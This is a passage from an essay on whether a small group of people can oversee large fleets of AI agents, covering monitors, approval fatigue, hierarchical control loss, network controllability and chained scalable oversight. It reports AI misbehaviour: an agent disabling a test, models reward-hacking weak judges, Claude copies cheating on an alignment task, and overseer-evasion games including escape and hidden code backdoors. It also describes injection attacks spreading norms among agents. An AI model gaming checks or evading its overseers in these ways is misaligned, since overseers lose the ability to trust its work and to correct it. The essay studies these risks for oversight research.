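Coverage of 100% means that a monitor checked every action, but neither coverage nor the block rate shows how many bad actions the monitors recognised. Yang notes that the block rate is not a rate of errors or dangerous behaviour, and it could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitors are lenient. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often the monitors detect known misbehaviour, and would want independent experts to try to get past them. Park lists both among the requirements for outside verification.

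People are also less directly involved in the work than before. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the AI research and development that Anthropic measured, and by August it led 26%. "Led" means that people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, published in October, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to another Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Both ratios count only agents that an employee directs. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that including fully autonomous agents would raise them. The study draws on employment records,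 data on AI use, surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The estimate converts the average number of tokens, or fragments of words, that agents produce per session into reading time. It doesn't include time to check whether the text is true.

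Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents, including building tools to see what the agents are doing. The share of their interactive Claude sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time rather than of their sessions. If employees spend much of the day outside Claude, managing agents could take up less than 22% of their time.

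The study calls human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Hochstein objects that it doesn't examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. For a controller, the word "bottleneck" is even more doubtful, because an agent that has stopped to wait for a person is under that person's control. But a company may see the wait as wasted time and try to eliminate it. One employee told the researchers of an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

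Anthropic was studying itself, and the outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. Its staff are also unusually committed to AI, though probably not uniquely so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

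Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they can't necessarily share what they see. METR had extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that redactions had occurred. A government that relied on such a report would have less evidence about the agents than METR did, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

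### Approval fatigue

Controllers could instead require agents to ask for approval before acting. Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, *the human in the loop illusion*, cites an approval rate of 93%. That figure alone doesn't show fatigue, because careful reviewers would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were reasonable.

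Changes in behaviour over time are more informative. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) The study concludes that people had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

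This is a reasonable reading of the figures, and it counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped looking. The reasons for interrupting are less encouraging. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons mostly concern getting the job done well, which is useful but different from watching for danger. The study also did not count harmful actions that nobody interrupted. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. Software is also easier to supervise than most work because people can run it to check whether it works.

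Human supervision also decreases as tasks get harder. Among customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, so the work that is hardest to understand gets the least human attention per step.

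### How overseeing agents may erode skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than boredom and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the emergencies. But people learn to handle emergencies by doing the routine work, so the better the automation, the less prepared they are when it fails.

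People who leave coding to agents may get worse at judging code, and newcomers may never learn how. Overseers under pressure also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who made that assumption would have missed the agent that switched off a test.

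The agents could then adapt to weaker overseers. If a company trains its models on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth, confident summaries over ones that make a reader stop and think, even if nobody intends this. The next generation of agents would be easier to approve but harder to check, and overseers would become still less careful.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, so its case rests on other people's research, much of which concerns individuals using a chatbot or a coding agent. The feedback loop it describes is a prediction. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. Another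 objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are part of the solution, but answer that explanations can be wrong and depend on the same human judgement that is wearing away.

The five controllers would have an advantage over the users in these studies because they wouldn't have to finish a task while supervising it, and their employer could make sure they never earned a bonus for approving work. But they would be further from the work than any user and would lose practice faster. Sampling could make matters worse. In the earlier example, where one action in 10,000 is faulty, each reviewer would read about 10,000 sound actions, or a month's work, for every faulty one, and few people would still be reading carefully by the time they reached it.

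Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including rotating staff, having them regularly work without AI, and having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The most useful remedy for a large fleet may be to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If 48 of the 4,800 actions in the daily sample were planted errors, the test would take 1% of the reviewers' time. It would also give each reviewer an error to find roughly five times a day, which might help keep them alert.

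### Watching only the exceptions

Defenders of small groups can reply that controllers only need to see the exceptions, just as the head of a large company doesn't read every invoice. Anthropic's autonomy study similarly holds that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This view is compatible with Ashby's law, because the controllers only need to distinguish the situations that call for different responses.

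The arithmetic supports the reply at first. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example flags 30,000 actions a day, including 270 of the 300 faulty ones. The reviewers still have time for only 4,800, but if they choose them at random from the flagged actions, they will see about 43 faulty ones a day. If they sampled at random from all the fleet's actions, they would see one every two days. The same ten people find about 90 times as many faults when they use a fairly crude monitor to narrow down what they review.

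A more selective monitor would let the reviewers read every alarm. At Anthropic's block rate of 0.002%, the example fleet would produce 60 alarms a day, which one reviewer could read in an hour. Other definitions of an exception would flag far too many actions. The autonomy study found that only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, but 0.8% of the fleet's 3 million daily actions is 24,000, five times what ten reviewers can read. A list of consequential actions would probably cover a larger share. If a person had to approve every irreversible action, the company would have to hire more reviewers or slow the agents down. Otherwise, it would have to let some of those actions through unread.

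Agents can raise exceptions themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when an agent is unsure and honest about it, but the oversight would not be independent, because the controllers would rely on the agents they oversee to tell them when it was needed.

It is harder for the controllers to tell whether a day with few alarms was a day with few faults. In the example, the monitor misses 30 faulty actions a day, or about one in every 100,000 actions it doesn't flag. If all ten reviewers stopped reading alarms and sampled the unflagged actions instead, they would find a faulty one about once a month. With a better monitor, missed faults would be rarer and take even longer to find, so the controllers may learn of a failure only from the damage it causes.

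Planting faults is faster here as well. If testers insert 100 faults into the fleet's work and the monitor flags 60, the controllers learn the same day that it misses about two in five faults of those kinds. They learn nothing about kinds the testers didn't think of. To plant the right faults, testers need to understand the fleet's possible failures better than the monitor's designers did, and that understanding comes largely from doing the work the agents have taken over.

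## Whether instructions from a few points reach the whole system

Controllers need to direct a fleet as well as see what it is doing, and most of their orders pass through other agents. The five controllers might tell an orchestrator to make some code pass its tests without altering the tests. The orchestrator divides the code among ten agents and tells each one to make its part pass, but leaves out the ban on altering tests. One agent then switches off a test, still following the only instruction it received.

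### Control loss in a hierarchy

Economists have studied this problem in companies. In "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that control loss limits how large a company can grow. Control loss is the part of a controller's intention that disappears as it passes through layers of delegation. In his model, each layer passes on a fraction *a* of the intention it receives, so *a*<sup>*n*</sup> remains after *n* layers.

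The number of layers depends on the span of control, which is the number of subordinates each supervisor directs. With a span of ten, one controller reaches 10 agents through one link, 100 through two and 10,000 through four, so a fleet of 30,000 needs five links. If each of the five links preserves 90% of the intention, 59% of it reaches the bottom, compared with 95% if each link preserves 99%. Wider spans reduce the loss because they need fewer links.

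| Span of control | Links needed for 30,000 agents | Intention that survives if a = 0.9 | If a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 100 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 200 | 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 90% | 99% |

Williamson's limit on the size of a company follows from the same arithmetic. With a span of ten and a = 0.9, an extra layer multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work by only nine. Wages therefore grow faster than output, and eventually another layer costs more than it brings in.

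One way to interpret the percentage of an intention that gets through is to imagine an order with 100 separate requirements, each with a 90% chance of surviving each link. After five links, about 59 would arrive. The harm depends on which ones are lost. An agent that misses the instructions for naming files does little damage, but one that never receives the ban on altering tests can defeat the purpose of the order.

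Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz replied in 1978, in "Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm", that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. In their model, employees, including supervisors, shirk unless someone might catch them. If they know when a check is coming, the losses build up from layer to layer and limit the size of the firm. If they don't know, the risk of being caught keeps every layer working, and loss of control no longer limits the firm's size.

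This is encouraging for controllers who check their agents' work at random. But the threat of discovery works on employees because they have wages to lose. An agent has no wage, though training or a forfeitable deposit might have a similar effect. The threat also doesn't prevent honest misunderstanding. The agent that switched off the test wasn't shirking, and a check would reveal the problem only afterwards.

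AI changes Williamson's arithmetic in the controllers' favour in two ways. First, software can put the controllers' exact words in front of every agent, for instance in a shared specification like Intent's, whereas a manager who relays an order usually rewords it. Such an order crosses one link instead of five. Second, spans can be wider, because an orchestrator can write to hundreds of subordinates in the time a human manager needs for one conversation, although it still has to deal with what they send back.

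Agents given identical instructions can still behave differently, because each has to work out what the instructions require in its own case. An agent told not to alter the tests may have to decide whether it can correct a spelling mistake in one, or delete a test for a feature that no longer exists. If 99% of the agents interpret the rule as the controllers meant it, 300 of the 30,000 do not. When the agents are copies of one model, they may well make the same mistake.

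Five people also can't write a separate assignment for every agent. Exact copying works for general goals and prohibitions, which are the same for every agent, but orchestrators still have to divide up the work. Each time an orchestrator writes an assignment, it can leave out something the controllers wanted.

### Counting driver nodes

Agents also pass work sideways and back up, so a fleet is usually a network rather than a strict hierarchy. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems with chosen inputs, has a precise test for whether signals at a few points can steer a whole network. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. This standard is very demanding for a fleet, because the controllers would have to be able to put each agent in any state, independently of all the others.

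The usual starting point is a linear model, in which effects are proportional to their causes and simply add up:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the N nodes, A records how strongly each node influences the others, u lists the controllers' signals, and B records which nodes receive them. In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that such a system is controllable if and only if the matrix [B, AB, A<sup>2</sup>B, …, A<sup>N−1</sup>B] has rank N. The first block describes the signals' direct effects, the second their effects one link further on, and so on. Rank N means that the signals can push the system in all N independent directions.

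Kalman's test requires knowing the strength of every link, which people seldom know for a large network. Structural controllability avoids this problem because it depends only on which links exist. If a network passes Kalman's test for one choice of strengths, it passes for all choices except rare ones in which effects cancel out exactly.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, used this idea to count the driver nodes, the points that need their own control signals before anyone can steer the whole network. Their method looks for a maximum matching, the largest possible set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. A node is matched if one of these links points to it. Every unmatched node needs its own signal, so the minimum number of driver nodes is

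N<sub>D</sub> = max(N − |M*|, 1)

where |M*| is the number of links in the maximum matching. If every node is matched, the controllers still need one signal to get started.

The number of driver nodes a network needs depends heavily on how its nodes are linked. In a chain of ten nodes, each node influences only the next. All nine links have different starts and different ends, so the matching contains all nine and the chain needs 10 − 9 = 1 driver node, at the beginning. In a hub with nine workers, all nine links start at the hub. The matching can contain only one of them, so the network needs 10 − 1 = 9 driver nodes: the hub and eight of the workers.

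The hub cannot be the only control point because a single broadcast cannot set each worker independently. If one worker responds twice as strongly as another, a signal that moves the second by one unit moves the first by two, and no signal can move the first up and the second down. The controllers can choose how far the two workers move, but they need another input to change that two-to-one ratio.

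A hierarchy consists of layers of hubs, so it does badly by this measure. A five-level fleet with one agent at the top and ten subordinates for every agent above the bottom level contains 11,111 agents, of which 1,111 have subordinates. Each of those 1,111 can contribute only one link to the matching, which leaves 10,000 driver nodes, as many as there are workers at the bottom. Liu and Barabási (2016) show in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that, in a network without loops, the number of independent quantities one node can control equals its level, counted from the bottom. The agent at the top of this hierarchy could therefore control five.

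When Liu and colleagues applied the method to real networks, the share of driver nodes ranged from 1.3% to 96.5%. The lowest share was in a network inside a manufacturing organisation, where one of 77 nodes was enough, and the highest was in a yeast gene regulation network. The share was 82% in a network of ownership among American companies, about 33% in the Texas power grid, and about 4% in a network inside a consulting firm.

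The difference comes mainly from how many links each node has. Dense networks with evenly spread links need few driver nodes, while sparse networks with a few very well-connected nodes need many. In large random networks, the share of nodes that must be drivers falls roughly as e<sup>−k/2</sup>, where k is the average number of links per node, incoming and outgoing together. With ten links per node, that share is about 0.7%. By this measure, agents that talk to many peers would be easier to steer than agents that each take orders from one superior.

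Liu and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the best-connected nodes tend not to be driver nodes. This is inconvenient for controllers because the well-connected orchestrators are the obvious agents to instruct. Control is also vulnerable to broken links. The chain needs only one driver node, but if any link breaks, the controllers need a second.

### When a hub can send different messages

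The hub in the example can only broadcast the same message to every agent, whereas a real orchestrator can tell Agent B to search for news and Agent C to extract figures. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) examines networks that allow such separate messages by assigning states to the links instead of the nodes. Each node works like a switchboard that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, and a control signal at a node can set each outgoing message separately.

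In this model, the driver nodes are those with more outgoing links than incoming ones, plus one node from each separate part of the network in which every node has equal numbers of both. The hub with nine workers now needs one driver node instead of nine. The five-level hierarchy needs 1,111 instead of 10,000, because every agent with subordinates is a driver node. Each orchestrator below the top receives one message and must send ten, so if the controllers don't determine how those ten differ, the orchestrator does.

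The switchboard model is closer to how agents work, and in it control matters most at the orchestrators. It is more favorable to a small group than the first count, but the hierarchy still has 1,111 orchestrators where someone other than the controllers would normally decide who does what. Five people making all those decisions themselves would each be responsible for about 222 orchestrators.

### Objections to the count

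The number of driver nodes also depends on what a node does when nothing is influencing it. In the model used by Liu and colleagues, such a node stays the same forever. *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2012) objects that most real nodes change by themselves. For example, proteins break down, and a neuron's activity returns to its resting level.

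Mathematically, this behaviour adds a link from each node to itself. No two of these self-links share a start or an end, so together they match every node, and the number of driver nodes falls to one for any network. A broadcast from the hub can now separate its workers if a signal's effect fades faster in some than in others. The hub could send a strong signal, wait until the effect has mostly faded in the faster workers, and then send an opposite signal. The workers still affected by the first signal would end up in a different state from the rest.

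Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one input can run a real network "neither reasonable nor practical" and take it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Liu and Barabási reply that real nodes do not all have independent dynamics. If every node has the same self-link, the number of driver nodes is the same as with no self-links. A fleet of copies of one model with the same settings might be closer to that case than to a group of workers who forget at different speeds.

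The objection by Cowan and colleagues also points to a limit that matters more to controllers than the count itself. Controllers who can move a system into a state can't necessarily keep it there. To hold several quantities at chosen values, they need at least as many independent inputs as quantities. If the five controllers each had one signal, they could hold at most five quantities steady, such as the fleet's spending or the rate at which it changes shared code, even if their signals could briefly bring all 50,000 agents into any arrangement.

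Control that is possible in principle may also take an unattainable amount of effort. Control theorists often measure effort by adding up the squared strength of the control signals over time. Liu and Barabási report that, when controllers drive only some of the nodes, the effort needed to reach the most difficult target grows as e<sup>N/N<sub>D</sub></sup>, where N is the number of nodes and N<sub>D</sub> is the number of driver nodes. Going from 10 to 20 nodes per driver multiplies the effort by about 22,000. With five driver nodes for 50,000 agents, the exponent would be 10,000, and e<sup>10,000</sup> has more than 4,000 digits.

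In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) tried to steer simulated networks from a random starting state to a random target. They sent signals only to the driver nodes, the smallest set of nodes that should in theory be enough to control the whole network. The networks often ended up far from the target because tiny rounding errors grew during the calculation until the result was wrong. Among random networks with an average of six or eight links per node, almost none of those that needed the fewest driver nodes in theory could be controlled in practice.

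Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty to long chains of influence. The effort grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and chains of more than seven nodes already exceeded their limit for practical control. The ten-node chain in the earlier example would therefore be impractical to control, even though it needs only one driver node. They recommend adding a few more signals at well-chosen nodes, which cuts the effort sharply. Some targets also take much less effort to reach than others, and Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that this variation depends strongly on the number of driver nodes.

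### Why linear models fit agents only loosely

None of these researchers had language models in mind, and an agent's behaviour is hardly linear. Repeating an instruction doesn't double its effect, and adding the word "not" can reverse it. Two instructions that each work alone may conflict when an agent receives both. An agent's state includes the text it has read so far, which no single number can represent. The network also changes as agents start other agents and shut down when they finish, whereas the basic theory assumes a fixed network.

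A linear model can still describe a nonlinear system near a state of balance, but it can wrongly class the system as controllable or uncontrollable. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car at rest. A linear model classes the car as uncontrollable because it implies that the car can never move sideways, yet a driver can get it into a parking space by turning the wheel while going forwards and backwards.

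Even a perfect diagram of which agents talk to each other would not be enough to tell whether a few of them can control the whole system. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2016) tested methods that rely on wiring alone, using networks whose nodes switch on and off, including models of yeast cell division and of body segments in fruit flies. The methods sometimes identified too few nodes and sometimes too many. The driver-node counts for a fleet are therefore best treated as a warning that a few inputs cannot control everything separately, not as estimates of how many agents the five would have to instruct.

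### Steering towards a common goal

Full control is also much more than most controllers want. Hierarchies are common even though they don't give the people at the top full control. Zafeiris and Vicsek (2017) argue in *Why we live in hierarchies* that this is mainly because hierarchies work better for groups of organisms than other arrangements do. A general doesn't need to be able to put each soldier in an arbitrary position. Likewise, the five controllers mostly want the same things from every agent, such as keeping customer data inside the company, and a broadcast is good enough for that.

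Control theory has a method for such cases called pinning control. The controllers choose a few nodes and keep correcting them towards the desired behaviour, and the other nodes follow because they adjust to their neighbours. Liu and Barabási describe simulations that aimed to make 1,000 oscillators move in step. Pinning more nodes always helped, and pinning the best-connected nodes worked better than pinning random ones. Corrections that were too strong could be as unhelpful as ones that were too weak.

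The best places to intervene therefore depend on the purpose. A common rule spreads best from well-connected nodes, which the first driver-node model tends not to select. But pinning works only if nodes adjust to their neighbours in a suitable way. Oscillators do this because of the equations that govern them, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models do too.

### Small committed groups among language models

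In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name, usually a single letter, from the same short list. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could see the results of their own last few turns, most often five, but nobody told them they belonged to a group.

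No agent was in charge, and the scoring rewarded agreement only within each pair. Groups of 24 agents, choosing from ten letters, still settled on a single letter. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the four models and took longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents based on Llama 3 also reached agreement.

The researchers then reduced the list to Q and M. An agent with no memory of earlier games showed no significant preference for either letter, but groups did. All 40 Llama 3 groups and all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, as did 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of the 40 Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups. The bias came from how agents reacted to their first few games. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure, but they treated the two letters differently when their first two games had both failed. By the third game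 they leaned slightly towards M, and further games reinforced that preference.

Ashery and colleagues tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with a group in which everyone used the same letter and remembered nothing else, then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent games succeeded, over a window of three games per group member. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention. M is the strong convention, which groups preferred, and Q is the weak one.

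| Model | Size of group | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, so some of the models were easier to sway than humans and others were harder. The figures for Llama 3 are not strictly comparable with the rest, because its agents remembered only three games, belonged to a larger group and took part in three runs of each test instead of ten. The Llama 2 result for M involved two thirds of the group, which is a majority, so it does not show a small group swaying a larger one.

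The zero in the table may be the most worrying figure for controllers, because it means groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents. If something similar happened with a rule that mattered, the five controllers could give every agent the right instruction and later find that the fleet had drifted to a different practice, although nobody had attacked it or reversed the instruction.

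These results about letters may not carry over to rules. The agents had no reason to prefer one letter to another, and the scoring rewarded them for agreeing with their partners. An agent firmly instructed not to alter tests has a reason to resist pressure from other agents, and in many tasks it can check who is right. The four models are also old and far less capable than current ones, each group contained only one model, and every agent was equally likely to meet every other. The thresholds varied so much among the four models that they offer little guidance about others.

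If the thresholds did carry over to a fleet of 50,000, 2% would be 1,000 agents and 21% would be 10,500. The five controllers could commit either number to a practice by copying one instruction. But if they can instruct 10,500 agents, they can presumably instruct all 50,000, and would have little need for a committed minority. The method would be more useful in a market of agents with many owners, where a controller may command only a small share of them.

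Like that controller, intruders cannot change every agent's instructions but may get hold of a few. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could influence the norms of a whole group through injection, which means hiding instructions in text that agents read. Agents that the attackers never touched would then help spread the new norms. A small committed group is therefore probably more useful to an intruder than to the owner of a fleet.

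Testing agents one at a time did not reveal the preference for M, and it would not reveal this weakness either. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test alignment in groups of models as well as in single models. The five controllers could do this in an isolated copy of the fleet by planting agents that consistently break a harmless rule, then adding more until the others begin to break it too.

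## Using trusted AI to extend the controllers' reach

Five people cannot read the work of 50,000 agents, but they may be able to test one model thoroughly. If they come to trust it, they can run thousands of copies of it to watch the agents. They can also have it check a stronger model, and then have that model check one that is stronger still. This chain of checks is called nested oversight. People directly examine only the weakest model, and they trust each later model because the one before it approved it.

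The idea dates from 2018, when Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this method as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. Other researchers proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate other models, and debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

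AI companies already monitor their agents automatically, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using schemes like these in production. The evidence for these schemes therefore comes from experiments and calculations.

### Scoring an overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate the chance that a chain of overseers holds. They treat each link as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model that tries to get past it, Houdini. Each player has an Elo score, as in chess, where only the difference between two players' scores matters. If the Guard's score is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

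p = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

When the scores are equal, the Guard has an even chance of winning. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11, and one 400 points ahead wins 10 in 11. To lose only one game in 100, the Guard has to be about 800 points ahead.

These scores measure skill at one kind of oversight, which is different from general ability. Engels and colleagues link the two with a three-part curve. Below some minimum general ability g<sub>1</sub>, a model's score stays at a low level E<sub>1</sub>. Between g<sub>1</sub> and a higher level g<sub>2</sub>, the score rises in a straight line, E<sub>1</sub> + α(g − g<sub>1</sub>), where g is the model's general ability and the slope α is how many points the score gains for each point of general ability. Above g<sub>2</sub> the score is flat again because more general ability no longer improves play, as when someone already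 plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

They tested the curve on a counting game with a known winning strategy. Language models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The curve's three parts appeared in the results, though some of the weaker models fitted it poorly. They measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, so the measure partly reflects what people like.

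### How many links a chain should have

A chain of n links climbs from the first overseer to the model at the top in n equal steps of general ability. It holds only if every link holds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

Adding links makes each contest more even, but it also adds contests that the overseers could lose. The table assumes that the model at the top is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and that both slopes are 1. It compares a game that favours neither side with one in which an overseer scores 400 points more than an equally able opponent.

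| Links | Ability gap at each link | Chain holds, no advantage | Chain holds, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If the overseer has no advantage, a longer chain is worse. Adding a second link halves the gap and raises the overseer's chance at each link from 9% to 24%, but the overseer then has to win twice. With the advantage, two links are best, because the overseer wins at each one 76% of the time. A third link makes each contest only slightly easier, which doesn't make up for having to win another one.

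The overseer's advantage matters far more than the length of the chain. Doubling the advantage to 800 points raises the best success rate to 94%, still with two links. Even that may not be enough for a company that trains new models all the time. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every use. At a 94% success rate, that chance falls below half by the twelfth use if the uses are independent.

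### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues had models play four games against each other to measure what advantage overseers have. They then calculated how often the best chain of overseers would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chain holds | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
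| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate has by far the highest score, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin. The last column is more encouraging, since in three of the games progress in AI would help the overseer more than its opponent. The exception is the game most like the work of the five controllers' fleet. In that game, smarter models produced more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot than working faults from weaker models.

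We can learn little about present systems from these percentages. Engels and colleagues tested 14 models between February and April 2025, the strongest a version of GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable. The whole group spanned only 274 points of general ability, so they never observed a gap of 400. They also tested only single links and calculated the chains from the results. Real links may depend on one another, which could make errors build up or partly cancel. The opponents were instructed to misbehave, and a model that has learned to misbehave in training may act differently. One model mostly refused to play the escaping AI.

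### Measurements with newer models

Later experiments have focused on helping the weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge was much less capable. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, solved 60.5% of the logic problems by itself, while its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%.

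The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it. One round of criticism produced nearly all the improvement, and letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable. With only five pairings, the explanation for the difference is still a hypothesis, but controllers can test whether a critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies its criticism before they rely on it.

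A reliable judge may become unreliable once a stronger model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as its reward. The stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. When they added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

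The highest accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, against 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge. But its arguments had to be limited to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, critics won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. An AI that assists the overseer can therefore also learn to exploit the overseer.

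People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed 507 people arguments about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct statement out of two from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

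This is some reason to keep people in the chain, although 57.6% is a poor score for a final authority choosing between only two options. People checking a model can also trust it too much, and more effort may not fix this. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

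None of these judges had to watch an agent at work and decide when to step in. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five recent models in that role on 87 runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, prevented the most damage. They also reasoned longest at each check, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. That suggests a cheap model can supervise well if it reasons at length. However, all the failures came from three weaker agents, so the result doesn't show that a supervisor can catch those of an agent stronger than itself.

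Nested oversight would also require weaker models to help train stronger ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do this. A method scored 0% if the strong student did only as well as its weak teacher, and 100% if the student did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 23% in a week with small models. The nine copies reached 97% after another five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and less well on code (47%), but brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

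Some of the copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student ignore its teacher and choose that answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. The company concludes that people will have to inspect methods as well as results, and that evaluation could replace a shortage of ideas as the main bottleneck in this research.

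### When overseers make the same mistakes

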